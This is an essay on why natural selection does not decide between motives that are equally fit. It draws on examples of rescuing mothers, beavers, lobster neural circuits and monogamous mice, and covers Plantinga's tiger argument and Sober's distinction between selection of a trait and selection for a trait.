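# Why natural selection does not fix motives: equally fit motives and what decides between them

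## What natural selection acts on, and what counts as a motive

Parents of many species protect their young. Biologists explain this by natural selection, since parents that protected their young left more descendants than parents that did not. That explanation leaves open what motivates a parent at the moment of acting. Suppose a mother sees her son slip off a riverbank and wades in to pull him out. She may be acting to end her own distress at seeing him in the water. She may instead be acting because she cares about the boy himself, and not to relieve her own feelings, however strong they are. Or she may want both his safety and her own relief, each for its own sake. The rescue looks the same in every case, and it raises the boy's chance of growing up to have children by the same amount.

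Evolution had a large part in giving human parents their motive, or mixture of motives, for rescuing their children. Does the advantage of rescuing children explain why parents have one motive rather than another, or does something else explain it? To put the question properly, we need to be clear about what selection acts on and what a motive is.

### Natural selection in outline

Natural selection occurs wherever the members of a population differ, offspring tend to inherit the differences, and the carriers of some variants leave more offspring than the carriers of others. The variants that reproduce better then become more common. The simplest version of the bookkeeping has two variants, A and B, which offspring inherit exactly. Let p be the share of the population that carries A, and let w_A and w_B be the average numbers of surviving offspring that carriers of each variant leave. The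 share of A in the next generation is

p′ = p·w_A / (p·w_A + (1 − p)·w_B).

If A starts at 10 per cent of the population and its carriers leave 2.2 offspring on average against 2.0 for B's, A's share after one generation is about 10.9 per cent. The advantage compounds, so after fifty generations at the same rates A's share is about 93 per cent.

Biologists write w for the fitness of a variant, meaning its expected reproductive success. They use the expected value because actual success also depends on luck. Lightning, for example, can kill a well-built animal before it breeds. When an act helps or harms relatives, biologists count those effects too, because relatives are likely to carry the same variant. Fitness also depends on circumstances. A readiness to wade into rivers after children adds little to fitness in a desert, so any claim about why a trait spread is a claim about its ancestral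 conditions, meaning the situations in which selection favoured it and how often each arose.

Carriers of A and B may differ in many ways, but the formula includes only their frequencies and their fitness, so a motive can affect p′ only by affecting w. An organism's fitness depends on what it does, what happens to it, and the energy and materials needed to build and run its body, including its brain.

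### The evolutionary reason and the proximate mechanism

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr's 1961 paper "Cause and effect in biology" shaped how most later biologists thought about explanation. It distinguished proximate causes from ultimate ones. The proximate causes of a bird's migration include the effect of day length on its hormones and the brain processes by which it orients and navigates. The ultimate causes lie in the history of selection that made its ancestors migrate. Biologists often describe this as the difference between "how" and "why". Scientific American's *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?* recounts that Baker, who studied the seasonal lives of birds, had already drawn the distinction in 1937.

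Mayr's use of "ultimate" for a kind of cause is unrelated to philosophers' use of the word for a kind of desire. To avoid confusion, "evolutionary reason" here means Mayr's ultimate cause, and "proximate mechanism" means the machinery inside the organism that produces the behaviour.

Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of ethology (the biological study of behaviour), made a finer division in 1963. A biologist can ask what causes a behaviour when it occurs, how it develops over an individual's lifetime, what it contributes to survival, and how it evolved from earlier forms. The first two questions concern the proximate mechanism, and the last two concern the evolutionary reason. Tinbergen offered the scheme as a practical division of labour and did not claim it was logically necessary. According to Taborsky (2014), later biologists have partly misunderstood this point.

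The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson illustrate the contrast in *Unto Others* (1998), their book on the evolution and psychology of unselfish behaviour, with two explanations of why a sunflower turns towards the sun. One is that ancestral plants that turned gathered more light and left more offspring than plants that did not. The other is that the two sides of the stem grow at unequal rates, which bends it. Both are correct, and they are connected because if turning evolved, a mechanism for turning had to evolve with it. A botanist who knows that turning was useful can therefore infer that a mechanism exists, but has to examine the inside of the stem to learn which one it is.

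Sober and Wilson treat the human mind in the same way. A mother's motive is part of the proximate mechanism of parental care, just as unequal growth is part of the proximate mechanism of turning. Mayr had insisted that proximate and evolutionary causes answer different questions and do not compete. "She went in because she loved him" and "she went in because ancestors who rescued their children left more descendants" can therefore both be true of one rescue. The evolutionary reason does not mean that the mother's love was a cover for a secret wish to spread her genes, which she may never have heard of.

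Biologists still disagree about how sharply proximate and evolutionary explanations can be separated. *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, a reassessment written fifty years after Mayr's paper, found his account still widely accepted, with good and bad effects, and linked it to continuing debates over development, cooperation and the ways organisms alter their own environments. The debate over development matters for motives because, if an animal's development produces some variants more readily than others, a proximate mechanism helps explain which variants were available to selection, and so helps explain the evolutionary result. This is compatible with Mayr's basic point that a motive and a history of selection are different things.

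### Motives, ultimate desires and instrumental desires

A motive here means an internal state that moves an organism towards an outcome or action. The definition is deliberately broad, and covers both a considered wish for a child's welfare and a bare urge to dig.

Creatures with beliefs, such as people, can want some things for their own sake and others only for what those things will bring. Sober and Wilson, whose definition the philosopher Brunero quotes when examining their argument, say that a person S wants M solely as a means to E if S wants M, S wants E, and S wants M only because S believes that getting M will help to get E. A desire that meets these conditions is instrumental. An ultimate desire is for something wanted for its own sake, and not only as a means.

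The mother who acts to end her distress wants her son out of the water as urgently as any other mother. But she wants it because she believes his safety will bring her relief, so her desire for his safety is instrumental and her desire for relief is ultimate. If a drug could have ended her distress at once, she would have had no further reason to rescue him. The mother who cares about the boy himself has an ultimate desire for his safety, so she would still have had a reason to rescue him after taking the drug. The mother with both motives has two ultimate desires. She may know that rescuing him will also soothe her, but her concern for him is not instrumental because she does not want him safe solely for the sake of relief. She would want him safe even if it brought her none.

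These definitions let Sober and Wilson state an old dispute precisely. Psychological egoism is the thesis that all our ultimate desires are directed at ourselves, while the altruism hypothesis holds that some are directed at other people. Both theses are about desires, whereas biologists use "altruism" for behaviour that lowers the actor's fitness and raises another's, so even a plant with no desires could be altruistic in their sense. A mother who rescues her son out of ultimate concern for him is a psychological altruist but usually not a biological one, because the rescue is likely to raise her own fitness.

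The third condition in Sober and Wilson's definition requires a belief about means and ends, but many animals that clearly have motives may have no such beliefs. Ethologists faced this problem early. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen described an instinct as a built-in motivational system that worked somewhat like a hydraulic mechanism. *Niko Tinbergen and questions of instinct* (Beer, 2020) recounts how critics objected to the assumption of innateness and found the model physiologically implausible, and how Tinbergen largely accepted their criticisms.

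*Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2005) describes motivation as the work of systems that assign value. These systems rank outcomes, set goals, apportion effort and trigger actions. The value comes from the animal, not from the thing valued. One organism cares for an infant, another hunts it, a parasite lives on it, and nothing about the infant determines which response is right. In the paper's example, an aversion to snakes, one component of the system identifies snakes by their look and movement, another registers how far the snake is from the animal or its young, and a third marks shorter distances as worse. The result has to be comparable with other values, because a parent may need to move closer to a python to pull a child from its coils.

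None of this requires an animal to reason about means and ends, but Tooby and colleagues still make a distinction similar to the philosophers'. They see no need at present to suppose that walking has its own evolved motivation, because an animal walks to get other things it values. Feeding and sex do need separate motivations, because no single standard would choose well among both foods and mates. So for an animal without beliefs, the closest thing to an ultimate desire is a value that its nervous system does not derive from any other value.

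Such a value may attach to something quite different from the reason the behaviour evolved. Beavers repair their dams, and the habit presumably spread because it helped hold back water. Yet *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reports that beavers plug holes in response to the sound of running water and ignore visible leaks that researchers have silenced. As far as those experiments show, the beaver's motive is to end a noise. The content of a motive is what it is directed at, such as relief, a child's safety or the end of a noise.

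### No foresight, and no response to content

Writers on evolution often say that natural selection is blind. They use the word to make two different claims, which are easy to confuse.

Selection has no foresight. No variant spreads today because it will be useful in a thousand generations, and mutations do not arise because an organism needs them. As Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1958) explained in a review of the field, ethologists who ask about the survival value of a behaviour want to know which function it served when selection favoured it. They are not looking for a purpose that anyone had in mind.

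The second claim is that selection responds to the content of a motive only through the motive's effects on reproduction. This is the claim at issue in the case of the three mothers, and it does not follow from the first. A sheepdog breeder might plan twenty generations ahead but record only how fast each dog pens the flock. Even with this foresight, the breeder could not use the records to distinguish a dog that likes herding from an equally fast dog that wants its handler's approval. A keeper with no plan, on the other hand, could breed only from pups whose brain scans show that they like herding, and so select on content without any foresight.

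A motive can affect reproduction through the act it produces, but also through how quickly it works, how reliably it works in different situations, how much brain tissue it requires, and whether others can read it in the face. If two motives differ in one of these ways and the difference changes how many offspring survive, selection can favour one of them for its effects.

The squirrel example, also from If Anyone Builds It, shows how the two claims get confused. Squirrels bury nuts when food is plentiful and eat some of them in winter. They need not know that the nuts will feed them later or that eating in winter helps spread their genes. They hoard because they want to hoard. One can imagine a squirrel that wants only to pass on its genes and buries nuts as part of a plan to survive until spring and mate. Yudkowsky and Soares say such squirrels don't exist because they would need a brain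 that understands winter, eating, mating and how they are connected. The ancestors of squirrels had to survive winter long before any such brain existed. Many variants arose without regard to need, and those with some compulsion to hide nuts survived more often.

That story is about missing foresight and which variants were available. It does not yet show that a squirrel's wants make no difference to selection, because the two squirrels differ in more than their wants. The planner needs a more elaborate brain, which uses more energy. It might also be the better hoarder. The few studies that Yudkowsky and Soares mention suggest that real squirrels fail to recover more than 70 per cent of the nuts they hide, apparently because they forget where they put them, and an animal that understood why it was burying nuts might choose more memorable places. Selection could therefore favour one squirrel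 over the other because of the nuts they recover and the energy they use. To isolate the second claim, we have to suppose that both animals bury the same nuts, recover the same number, use the same energy and are alike in everything else that affects their survival and breeding. Their values of w are then equal, even though one wants nuts in the ground and the other wants descendants.

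## The argument that selection leaves motives undecided

The reasoning about the two squirrels also covers the mothers on the riverbank. Written out in general form, it has three premises:

1. Natural selection responds only to heritable differences in reproduction.
2. A motive affects reproduction only through the behaviour it causes and the cost of building and running it.
3. Several different motives caused, or would have caused, the same behaviour in ancestral conditions at similar cost.

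So selection does not explain why one of these motives evolved and not another.

Selection may well explain why mothers have some motive that gets children out of rivers, because mothers who stood and watched left fewer descendants. But if concern for the child and a wish for relief would have served equally well, selection does not explain why mothers have one rather than the other. Similarly, hiring only strong swimmers explains why everyone on a ferry's crew can swim, but not why most of them learned in lakes.

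### What the premises claim

Selection responds only to heritable differences in reproduction, as the formula for p′ implies. If carriers of A and B have equal fitness, the formula reduces to p′ = p, so A's share does not change. Differences in fitness must also be heritable for selection to act on them. Suppose that whether a mother seeks relief or cares about the child depends only on how her own parents raised her, with no inherited difference between the two groups. Natural selection on genes could not then favour either motive, even if one of them saved more children.

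The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* applies this premise to motives. On its account, a genetically based disposition to care about others for their own sake evolves if and only if it spreads the genes behind it more effectively than the traits produced by rival versions of those genes spread theirs. Caring does better than indifference by this standard, but a disposition to relieve one's own distress would spread its genes just as effectively as caring if it led to the same rescues.

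It is hard to deny that motives affect fitness only through behaviour and the resources they use, if "behaviour" includes how quickly and reliably the mother acts. The exception is when other individuals can detect the motive itself and treat whoever has it differently.

The argument depends most heavily on the factual claim that several motives produce the same behaviour and burden the organism to a similar degree. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still hold that real motives rarely tie in fitness. Putting the argument in symbols helps show what a tie requires.

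### Fitness as a sum over situations

Let s stand for a situation, and let p(s) be its frequency in ancestral conditions, as a share of all the situations that arose. Let b_m(s) be what an organism with motive m does in situation s. Let w(s, b) be the expected number of surviving offspring of an organism that does b in s, and let c(m) be the cost of the motive, measured in offspring forgone. The fitness of motive m is then

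W(m) = Σ p(s) · w(s, b_m(s)) − c(m),

where the sum runs over all situations.

This simplification treats a life as though its outcome depended on a single situation, and it assumes that the value of an act does not depend on how many others share the motive. It also treats the frequencies of situations as fixed, although a motive can lead an animal into some situations and away from others. A mother who dreads distress, for example, might keep her children away from rivers altogether. The formula can account for this by counting her choice as behaviour in an earlier situation, but then she no longer behaves in the same way as a mother without the dread.

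The table gives invented numbers for the relief-seeking mother, the caring mother and an indifferent mother who feels nothing when her son falls in. Each entry shows what the mother does and her expected number of surviving offspring if she does it.

| Situation | p(s) | Seeks relief | Cares about the child | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child safe on the bank | 0.9 | carries on: 2.0 | carries on: 2.0 | carries on: 2.0 |
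| Child in the river | 0.1 | rescues: 1.9 | rescues: 1.9 | stays put: 1.5 |
| Child in the river, and a drug has ended the mother's distress | 0 | stays put: 1.5 | rescues: 1.9 | stays put: 1.5 |
| Cost of the motive, c(m) | | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Fitness, W(m) | | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.91 |

Indifference uses the fewest resources of the three motives, but selection works against it because of what happens at the river. Suppose each kind of mother starts as a third of the population and daughters inherit their mothers' motive exactly. After 300 generations, fewer than one mother in 200 is indifferent, and relief-seekers and carers each make up just under half of the population. Selection has almost eliminated indifference without changing the ratio of relief-seekers to carers.

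To see why, subtract the fitness of one motive, n, from that of another, m:

W(m) − W(n) = Σ p(s) · [w(s, b_m(s)) − w(s, b_n(s))] − [c(m) − c(n)].

In the drug row, the bracketed term in the sum is 1.9 − 1.5 = 0.4 when the caring mother is compared with the relief-seeking one. Its weight is p(s) = 0, so it adds nothing to the difference in fitness, whatever its size. Two motives are therefore exactly equal in fitness if they differ only where p(s) = 0 and carry the same fitness penalty, however differently they lead organisms to behave once conditions change.

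Two motives are behaviourally equivalent across a range of situations if they produce the same behaviour in every situation s in that range, so that b_m(s) = b_n(s), even if they differ outside it. For past selection, the relevant range is the set of situations where p(s) was above zero. Motives that are equivalent across that range and place the same burden on the organism are equally fit. Motives that produce different behaviour can also be equally fit. For example, one mother might run along the bank before wading in, while another wades in at once, and their fitness is the same if the two methods save equally many children at equal risk.

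### Differences too small for selection to settle

Only something really new, such as a synthetic drug, has a past frequency of exactly zero. Many situations that separate two motives must have come up now and then, and each gives one motive a small advantage. In an infinite population, a motive with any consistent advantage, however small, would eventually replace the other. Real populations are finite, so luck in who survives and breeds moves the frequency of every variant up and down from one generation to the next, which biologists call genetic drift.

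Drift is stronger when the effective population size (Ne) is smaller. Ne is the size of an idealised population, in which every member has the same chance of breeding, that would drift as much as the real one. It is almost always smaller than the actual number of individuals. *Limitations of Darwinian Selection in a Finite Population*, by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, argues that drift can nullify even positive selection, depending on Ne.

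A draft chapter by the geneticist Michael Lynch, *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* (2020), treats a mutation as effectively neutral when 4Ne·s is less than 1. Here s is the advantage or disadvantage that comes with one copy of the mutated gene. (It has nothing to do with the situations above.) Animals usually carry two copies of each gene. If each copy adds s, an animal with two copies has an advantage of d = 2s over an animal with none, and the condition becomes

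d < 1/(2Ne).

Below that value, which variant takes over depends mainly on chance. Lynch puts Ne at around 10,000 for some vertebrates, which gives a threshold of 1/20,000, or 0.00005.

Two hypothetical motives in a species with Ne = 10,000 and an average fitness of 1 lead to the same behaviour except in one kind of emergency, where one of them reduces fitness by 1 per cent. If that emergency makes up 1 in 1,000 of the relevant situations, the overall difference in fitness is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. This is a fifth of the threshold, so chance determines which motive spreads. If the emergency makes up 1 in 50, the difference is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, which is four times the threshold and large enough for selection to act on.

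The change at the threshold is gradual. In standard theory, a new mutation to the better motive is about e^(2Ne·d) times as likely to take over a population with the worse one as the reverse mutation is to take over a population with the better one. For the rare emergency this ratio is e^0.2, or about 1.2, so the better motive has only a slight edge. For the common one it is e^4, or about 55. If mutations arose equally often in both directions, over a very long history the population would have the better motive about 55 per cent of the time in the rare case and about 98 per cent in the common one.

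The outcome depends on how much is lost when the motives diverge. With a loss of 1 per cent, they have to diverge in about 1 in 200 situations to reach the threshold. But a mother of five who lets one child drown loses a fifth of her surviving offspring, and with a loss that large, divergence in 1 in 4,000 situations is enough. Two motives for rescuing children therefore remain almost equally fit only if they diverge very rarely, or in cases where the difference has little effect on fitness.

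Population size matters as much. In a species with an Ne of one million, the threshold is 0.0000005. The difference of 0.00001 that chance governed in the smaller population is twenty times that threshold, so selection can act on it. The same two motives could therefore be nearly tied in one species but not in another.

There is some evidence that many genetic changes have effects this small. *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* reports that studies of gene frequencies in a range of multicellular species commonly suggest that between 10 and 50 per cent of mutations do harm smaller than 0.00001. Lynch warns that such figures describe random mutations in general and have no connection to particular traits. They make near-ties unsurprising, but we cannot infer from them how often a mutation that redirects a motive would be a near-tie.

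The same threshold applies to fitness differences that arise from the resources each motive requires. A squirrel that plans for winter needs extra brain tissue, and maintaining that tissue probably lowers fitness by far more than one part in 20,000. A mutation that attaches an existing urge to a different cue may need no extra tissue. Near-ties in fitness are therefore more plausible between motives of similar complexity than between a simple urge and a plan.

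### Evidence that different mechanisms give the same behaviour

Biologists can't rerun human evolution with different motives, but they can check whether different internal arrangements produce the same output. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from the lobster. A small cluster of nerve cells in its stomach system produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely the properties of these cells and their connections must be tuned to produce the rhythm.

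Prinz and colleagues reduced the circuit to three model neurons joined by seven synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. They made five or six versions of each neuron and gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no effect to near-complete control of the receiving cell. They then simulated all 20,250,000 combinations. About 20 per cent of these circuits, 4,047,375, fired in the right order. For a stricter test, they took recordings from 99 lobsters and measured 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. In 452,516 circuits, or 2.2 per cent of the total, all 15 features fell within the range found in real animals.

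Those circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 possible combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. Two circuits with very similar rhythms differed at least threefold in every neuron and synapse setting that the paper compares. Prinz and colleagues also picked out groups of circuits whose rhythms matched a chosen example to within 10 per cent on all 15 features. Within these groups, most synapses still ranged from absent to very strong. If a lobster's survival depends on the rhythm, selection for the rhythm alone could not have singled out one of these arrangements.

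These are simulations of a simplified circuit, and Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, questioned whether searching a database of models is an adequate way to learn how animals build real circuits. A model can show that a combination of settings would work without showing that any lobster has it. Measurements in living animals partly answer this worry. Prinz and colleagues cite recordings in which the strength of particular electrical currents in the same identifiable neuron differs severalfold between individuals. A plausible explanation for this variety is that neurons adjust themselves towards a target level of activity, so that a change in one property can make up for a change in another. Grashow, Brookings and Marder (2010) describe evidence for this in *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions*.

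A more recent paper, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, comes closer to natural selection because its circuits were artificially evolved. In one set, the circuits had closely similar lobster-like rhythms, yet 7 of their 15 settings spanned more than 94 per cent of the allowed range. The set was too small to work out how the settings depended on one another.

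A study of parental care offers evidence closer to the example of the mothers on the riverbank. Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, compared two closely related species that can interbreed in the laboratory. Old-field mice are monogamous and the fathers do much of the parenting, while deer mice are promiscuous and the fathers do little. The researchers gave each parent nesting material and, half an hour later, one of its own pups. They scored the nest, timed how long the parent licked and huddled over the pup, and recorded whether it retrieved the pup by picking it up in its mouth and moving it.

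They first checked that the difference was heritable by swapping newborn pups between the species. Once grown, the swapped mice mostly cared for their own young as other members of their biological species did. The exceptions were deer mouse males raised by old-field parents, which licked and retrieved their pups even less than other deer mouse males. If they had learned care from their foster parents, we would expect them to do both more.

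Bendesky and colleagues then crossed the species and tested 769 second-generation hybrids, in which the two species' genes were thoroughly mixed. They found 12 regions of the genome that affected care, 8 of which had different effects in males and females. Old-field mothers and fathers build nests, lick and huddle about equally, although fathers retrieve fewer pups. The researchers concluded that the two sexes had evolved similarly high levels of care by different genetic routes.

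Different genes could still produce the same brain mechanism in both sexes. Mothers go through pregnancy and birth and fathers do not, so the sexes may need different genes to reach the same state. *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice*, a later comparison of the two species, partly supports this. It found that, in a brain region important for parenting, gene activity differed much less between the sexes in old-field mice than in deer mice. The mouse results therefore show that similar care can have different genetic causes, but they are weaker evidence that mothers and fathers have different mechanisms of care.

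### From different mechanisms to different motives

The argument needs different motives, and even clear proof of different mechanisms would not establish them. Two lobsters with differently tuned stomach circuits do not want different things. Two human mothers could have differently wired brains and both care about their sons for the sons' own sake. Many circuits can amount to one motive, just as many motives can produce one behaviour. If every circuit that could drive a rescue amounted to concern for the child, selection for rescue would settle the motive and leave only the wiring open.

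Two mechanisms count as different motives only if they are directed at different things. One way to identify an animal's motive is to separate things that normally go together and see which the animal pursues. Researchers did this by silencing leaks in beaver dams. A beaver that wants to stop the sound and one that wants to stop the leak do the same work when leaks make noise, but only the second has a reason to repair a silent leak.

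Neuroscientists have found a similar pattern in neural circuits. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that circuits have far more adjustable properties than their output has features, so many different circuits must produce the same output. Their differences stay hidden until a disturbance, such as a current injected into one cell, reveals them. But a difference that appears under disturbance need not be a difference in aim. A mother who faints on the bank and a relief-seeking mother who has taken the drug both fail to rescue their sons, but only the second failure is evidence of what the mother wanted.

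The mouse experiments offer some evidence about motives, because they show which parts of parental care go together. Hybrid fathers that huddled more also licked more, with a correlation of 0.88, while nest building was much more weakly related to the other behaviours. One region of the genome affected huddling, licking and retrieving together in fathers, while others affected only nest building. The hormone vasopressin also seems to affect only nest building. Deer mice, the poorer nest builders, make more of it in a part of the brain that controls nesting. When Bendesky and colleagues injected it into the brains of old-field parents, the animals built worse nests but licked, huddled and retrieved as before.

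These results fit a general drive to tend pups alongside a separate urge to build. A mouse with one general drive and a mouse with a separate urge for each task might look after an ordinary litter equally well and differ only in unusual circumstances. That would be a difference in motive, or close to one. The experiments do not show what the general drive is directed at. It might be the pup's safety, an end to its cries or the warmth of its body against the parent's.

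### What does not follow

On this argument, selection could still have ruled out most motives, just as the strict test ruled out nearly 98 per cent of the simulated lobster circuits. The same synapse was weak in almost all of the circuits that passed. A mother would fail to save her drowning child if she were indifferent to him, delighted in his screams, or felt a concern so slow that it moved her only after the current had carried him off. The more varied the situations in which ancestors had to act well, the fewer motives would have produced the right behaviour in all of them. Prinz and colleagues similarly suggested that fewer circuits would have passed if each had also had to work under the chemical signals that alter the rhythm in living animals.

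Motives need not be random even if selection does not explain why one evolved and not an equally fit rival. Something else may explain it, and may even make one of them far more likely. In the earlier example, where two motives differed in fitness by only 0.00001, the population had the better one 55 per cent of the time if mutations arose equally often in both directions. If mutations to the slightly worse motive arose ten times as often as mutations to the better one, the population would have the worse motive about 89 per cent of the time.

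## Whether there is a fact about which motive was selected

Someone who says that selection leaves motives undecided could mean any of three things:

- The causal claim: selection did not cause one motive to win over an equally fit rival.
- The evidential claim: nobody can tell from the history of selection which of the rivals won.
- The no-fact claim: there is no fact about what the winning motive is directed at.

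If motives are equally fit, the causal claim is true. The other two claims need further argument. Here, "the history of selection" means which variants competed, how each behaved, and how well each reproduced on average.

Suppose that in some ancestral population no mutation towards concern for the child arose, and relief-seeking mothers competed only with indifferent ones and replaced them. Selection did not favour relief over concern, because there were no caring mothers to outbreed. But anyone who knew this history would know which motive spread, so in this case the causal claim is true and the evidential claim is false.

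Suppose that both motives arose and did equally well until luck eliminated one of them. The history fits either outcome, so the evidential claim is true. But there is still a fact about what the surviving mothers want. If we gave one of them the drug that ends distress, whether she waded in or stayed put would be evidence of what she wants.

The claim that there is no fact about which motive was selected is much stronger. It is true only if two descriptions of the motive would still be equally correct for someone who knew the creature's whole history, its nervous system and what it would do in every possible test.

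### Paul and the tiger

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga's argument about belief relies on the same kind of tie. In a passage quoted by Stephen Law (2009), a hungry tiger approaches Paul, a prehistoric hominid. The obvious reason for Paul to run is that he wants to live and believes the tiger is dangerous, but many other pairs of belief and desire would make him run too. He might want to be eaten, but always run off to look for a likelier tiger because he doubts that the one in front of him will eat him. Or he might think the tiger is a big friendly cat, want to pet it, and believe that the way to pet it is to run away from it. Paul survives in every version because he runs, so selection acts on the running, whatever belief and desire caused it.

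Plantinga (2000), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, extends the point from a single escape to a whole course of behaviour. He imagines a tribe who think everything is a witch or a demon. They believe, for example, that one witch is good to eat and that a certain demon may eat them. If they attribute the right properties to the right things, they eat and flee as well as anyone else, although nearly all their beliefs are false.

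Plantinga argues against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He claims that if naturalism is true and our cognitive faculties evolved, the probability that those faculties are reliable, so that most of our beliefs are true, is either low or impossible to estimate. In his view, anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution and understands this has a reason to stop trusting their own faculties. They should then stop trusting every belief those faculties produce, including naturalism.

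Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, reply that a trait's chance of evolving depends on its availability as well as its fitness. Zebras run from lions instead of firing machine guns at them because no ancestral zebra had a machine gun, not because running works better. Plantinga would have to show that useful systems of false belief existed among our ancestors, and Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think he could.

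They also find a gap in the step from behaviour to truth. Even if true sets of beliefs are no more likely to evolve than false ones among the sets that produce adaptive behaviour, true sets may be more likely to evolve overall, because a larger share of them may produce adaptive behaviour. As an invented example, suppose 60 per cent of true sets and 10 per cent of false sets produce adaptive behaviour, and that one in five of these adaptive sets evolves, whether true or false, while no others do. Then 12 per cent of true sets evolve, but only 2 per cent of false ones. The same reasoning applies to motives. A motive's content may make no difference to fitness once behaviour is fixed, but some contents may produce adaptive behaviour far more often than others.

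In *Probability and defeaters*, Plantinga (2003) admitted an error in a preliminary argument that Fitelson and Sober had attacked, but maintained that the error did not affect his main argument. Fitelson and Sober had also objected to the main argument, because people who accept evolution and naturalism may have other reasons to trust their faculties. Plantinga replied that any such reason would come from those same faculties.

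Paul's odd pairs of belief and desire also stop protecting him when circumstances change. A Paul who wants to be eaten needs one false belief to save him from the tiger, another for the crocodile and another for the bear. If he watches the tiger eat a companion, he may conclude that it would eat him too, and walk up to it. Our ancestors faced many kinds of danger, so a desire to be eaten would have been a serious handicap. This reply does not work against the example of the tribe, whose beliefs are all false in the same way and guide them correctly through every danger. The point about availability is more persuasive against that example.

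Law (2012) argues that there may be conceptual links between a belief's content and the believer's behaviour. For example, if a belief regularly sends thirsty people south, it can hardly be the belief that the only water lies to the north. Law argues that, given such links, selection for useful behaviour would favour true beliefs even if a belief's truth had no causal effect of its own. Plantinga's examples require us to reassign contents freely while holding behaviour fixed, which we cannot do if Law is right.

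These replies help defend the reliability of belief, but they do much less to distinguish between motives. The relief-seeking mother on the riverbank doesn't need false beliefs. She correctly believes that her son may drown and that pulling him out will end her distress. She doesn't need a new belief for each new danger either, since seeing him near a fire or a cliff edge distresses her too.

### Selection of a trait and selection for a trait

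Plantinga's rival beliefs and desires would belong to different individuals. A separate problem arises when two traits always occur together in the same individuals. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. If animals with hearts outbreed animals without them, both pumping and thumping become more common, which raises the question of whether there was selection for the pumping, the noise or both.

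Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, answers with a distinction he had introduced in 1984. Selection *of* a trait occurs when individuals that have it are fitter on average than individuals that lack it. Selection *for* a trait occurs when having it causes individuals to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives present in the population. In the heart example, there was selection of both traits but selection only for pumping.

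Sober's illustration was a child's toy. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes it with coloured balls. A cylinder has three levels, separated by two layers with holes, and the holes in the upper layer are bigger. The small balls are all red, the medium ones blue and the large ones yellow. After a shake, the balls at the bottom are all small and red, but they got there because they were small. A small yellow ball would also have fallen to the bottom, and a large red one would have stayed at the top.

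If some small green balls are added to the toy, they fall to the bottom with the red ones, and nothing about the toy favours either colour. Equally fit motives are similar, except that a mother's motive causes the rescue, whereas a ball's colour plays no part in its fall. This difference matters because Sober defines selection for a trait by comparison with the alternatives present. There was selection for concern where the alternative was indifference, and likewise for relief-seeking. There was no selection for concern over relief-seeking, or the reverse. The causal claim is about this last comparison, and it is compatible with each motive having been useful.

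### Can selection distinguish traits that always occur together?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini attacked this use of "selection for" in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010). Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, reconstructs their argument for two traits, T and T*, that always occur together in a population:

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, certain counterfactuals must be true, such as that T would spread and T* would not if the two came apart.
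2. Those counterfactuals can be true only if selection is a mind that chooses between the traits, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too heavily on circumstances.

So there is no selection for T rather than T*. On this reading, biologists cannot know whether selection favoured pumping or thumping because there is no fact about which one it favoured.

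Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini sometimes made a weaker claim. In a letter reprinted in Cobb (2010), *In the TLS, F & P-P claim an “egregious misreading”*, they accept that causes of fitness differ from things merely correlated with it, and that scientists can separate the two by experiment. They object that only creatures with minds can run experiments, and that Darwin's theory offers no other mechanism by which selection could separate them.

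But a process can depend on a cause that no one has identified. Small balls fall through the toy because of their size, even if no one tests this. Sober replies that "selection for" is a causal notion, so anyone who accepts that there are facts about what causes reproductive success already accepts that there are facts about selection for. A biologist could muffle an animal's heart without stopping its blood flow, or stop the blood flow without removing the noise, and see which change harmed the animal. The experiment would reveal a causal difference that already existed.

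Sober also rejects the claim that there are no laws. In a randomly mating population where sons and daughters cost the same to rear, a surplus of males produces selection for having daughters. This generalisation supports counterfactuals because it covers what would happen in any such population. In an earlier discussion of the toy, Fodor had conceded that its structure determines which trait it sorts for. Sober asks why the structure of mechanisms in nature could not also determine which trait they select for.

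The causal reply succeeds wherever one trait could occur without the other, but some properties always occur together. The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher, in a review of the book that one of Cobb's readers quotes, point out that a ball with a radius of one inch also has a diameter of two inches. There is a fact about whether a sieve sorts balls by size or by colour, but not about whether it sorts them by radius or by diameter.

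A letter in the London Review of Books applies similar reasoning to polar bears. Dyeing their fur green could show whether its whiteness matters or only its warmth. It could not show whether the bears benefit from being white or from matching their surroundings, because a green bear does not match the snow either. The writer thinks biologists do not need a test that separates those two. But a white bear on dark ground would be white without matching, whereas nothing could have the radius without the diameter. A mother's relief and her child's safety can also each occur without the other, so the sieve example does not support the claim that there is no fact about her motive.

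### The frog and the fly

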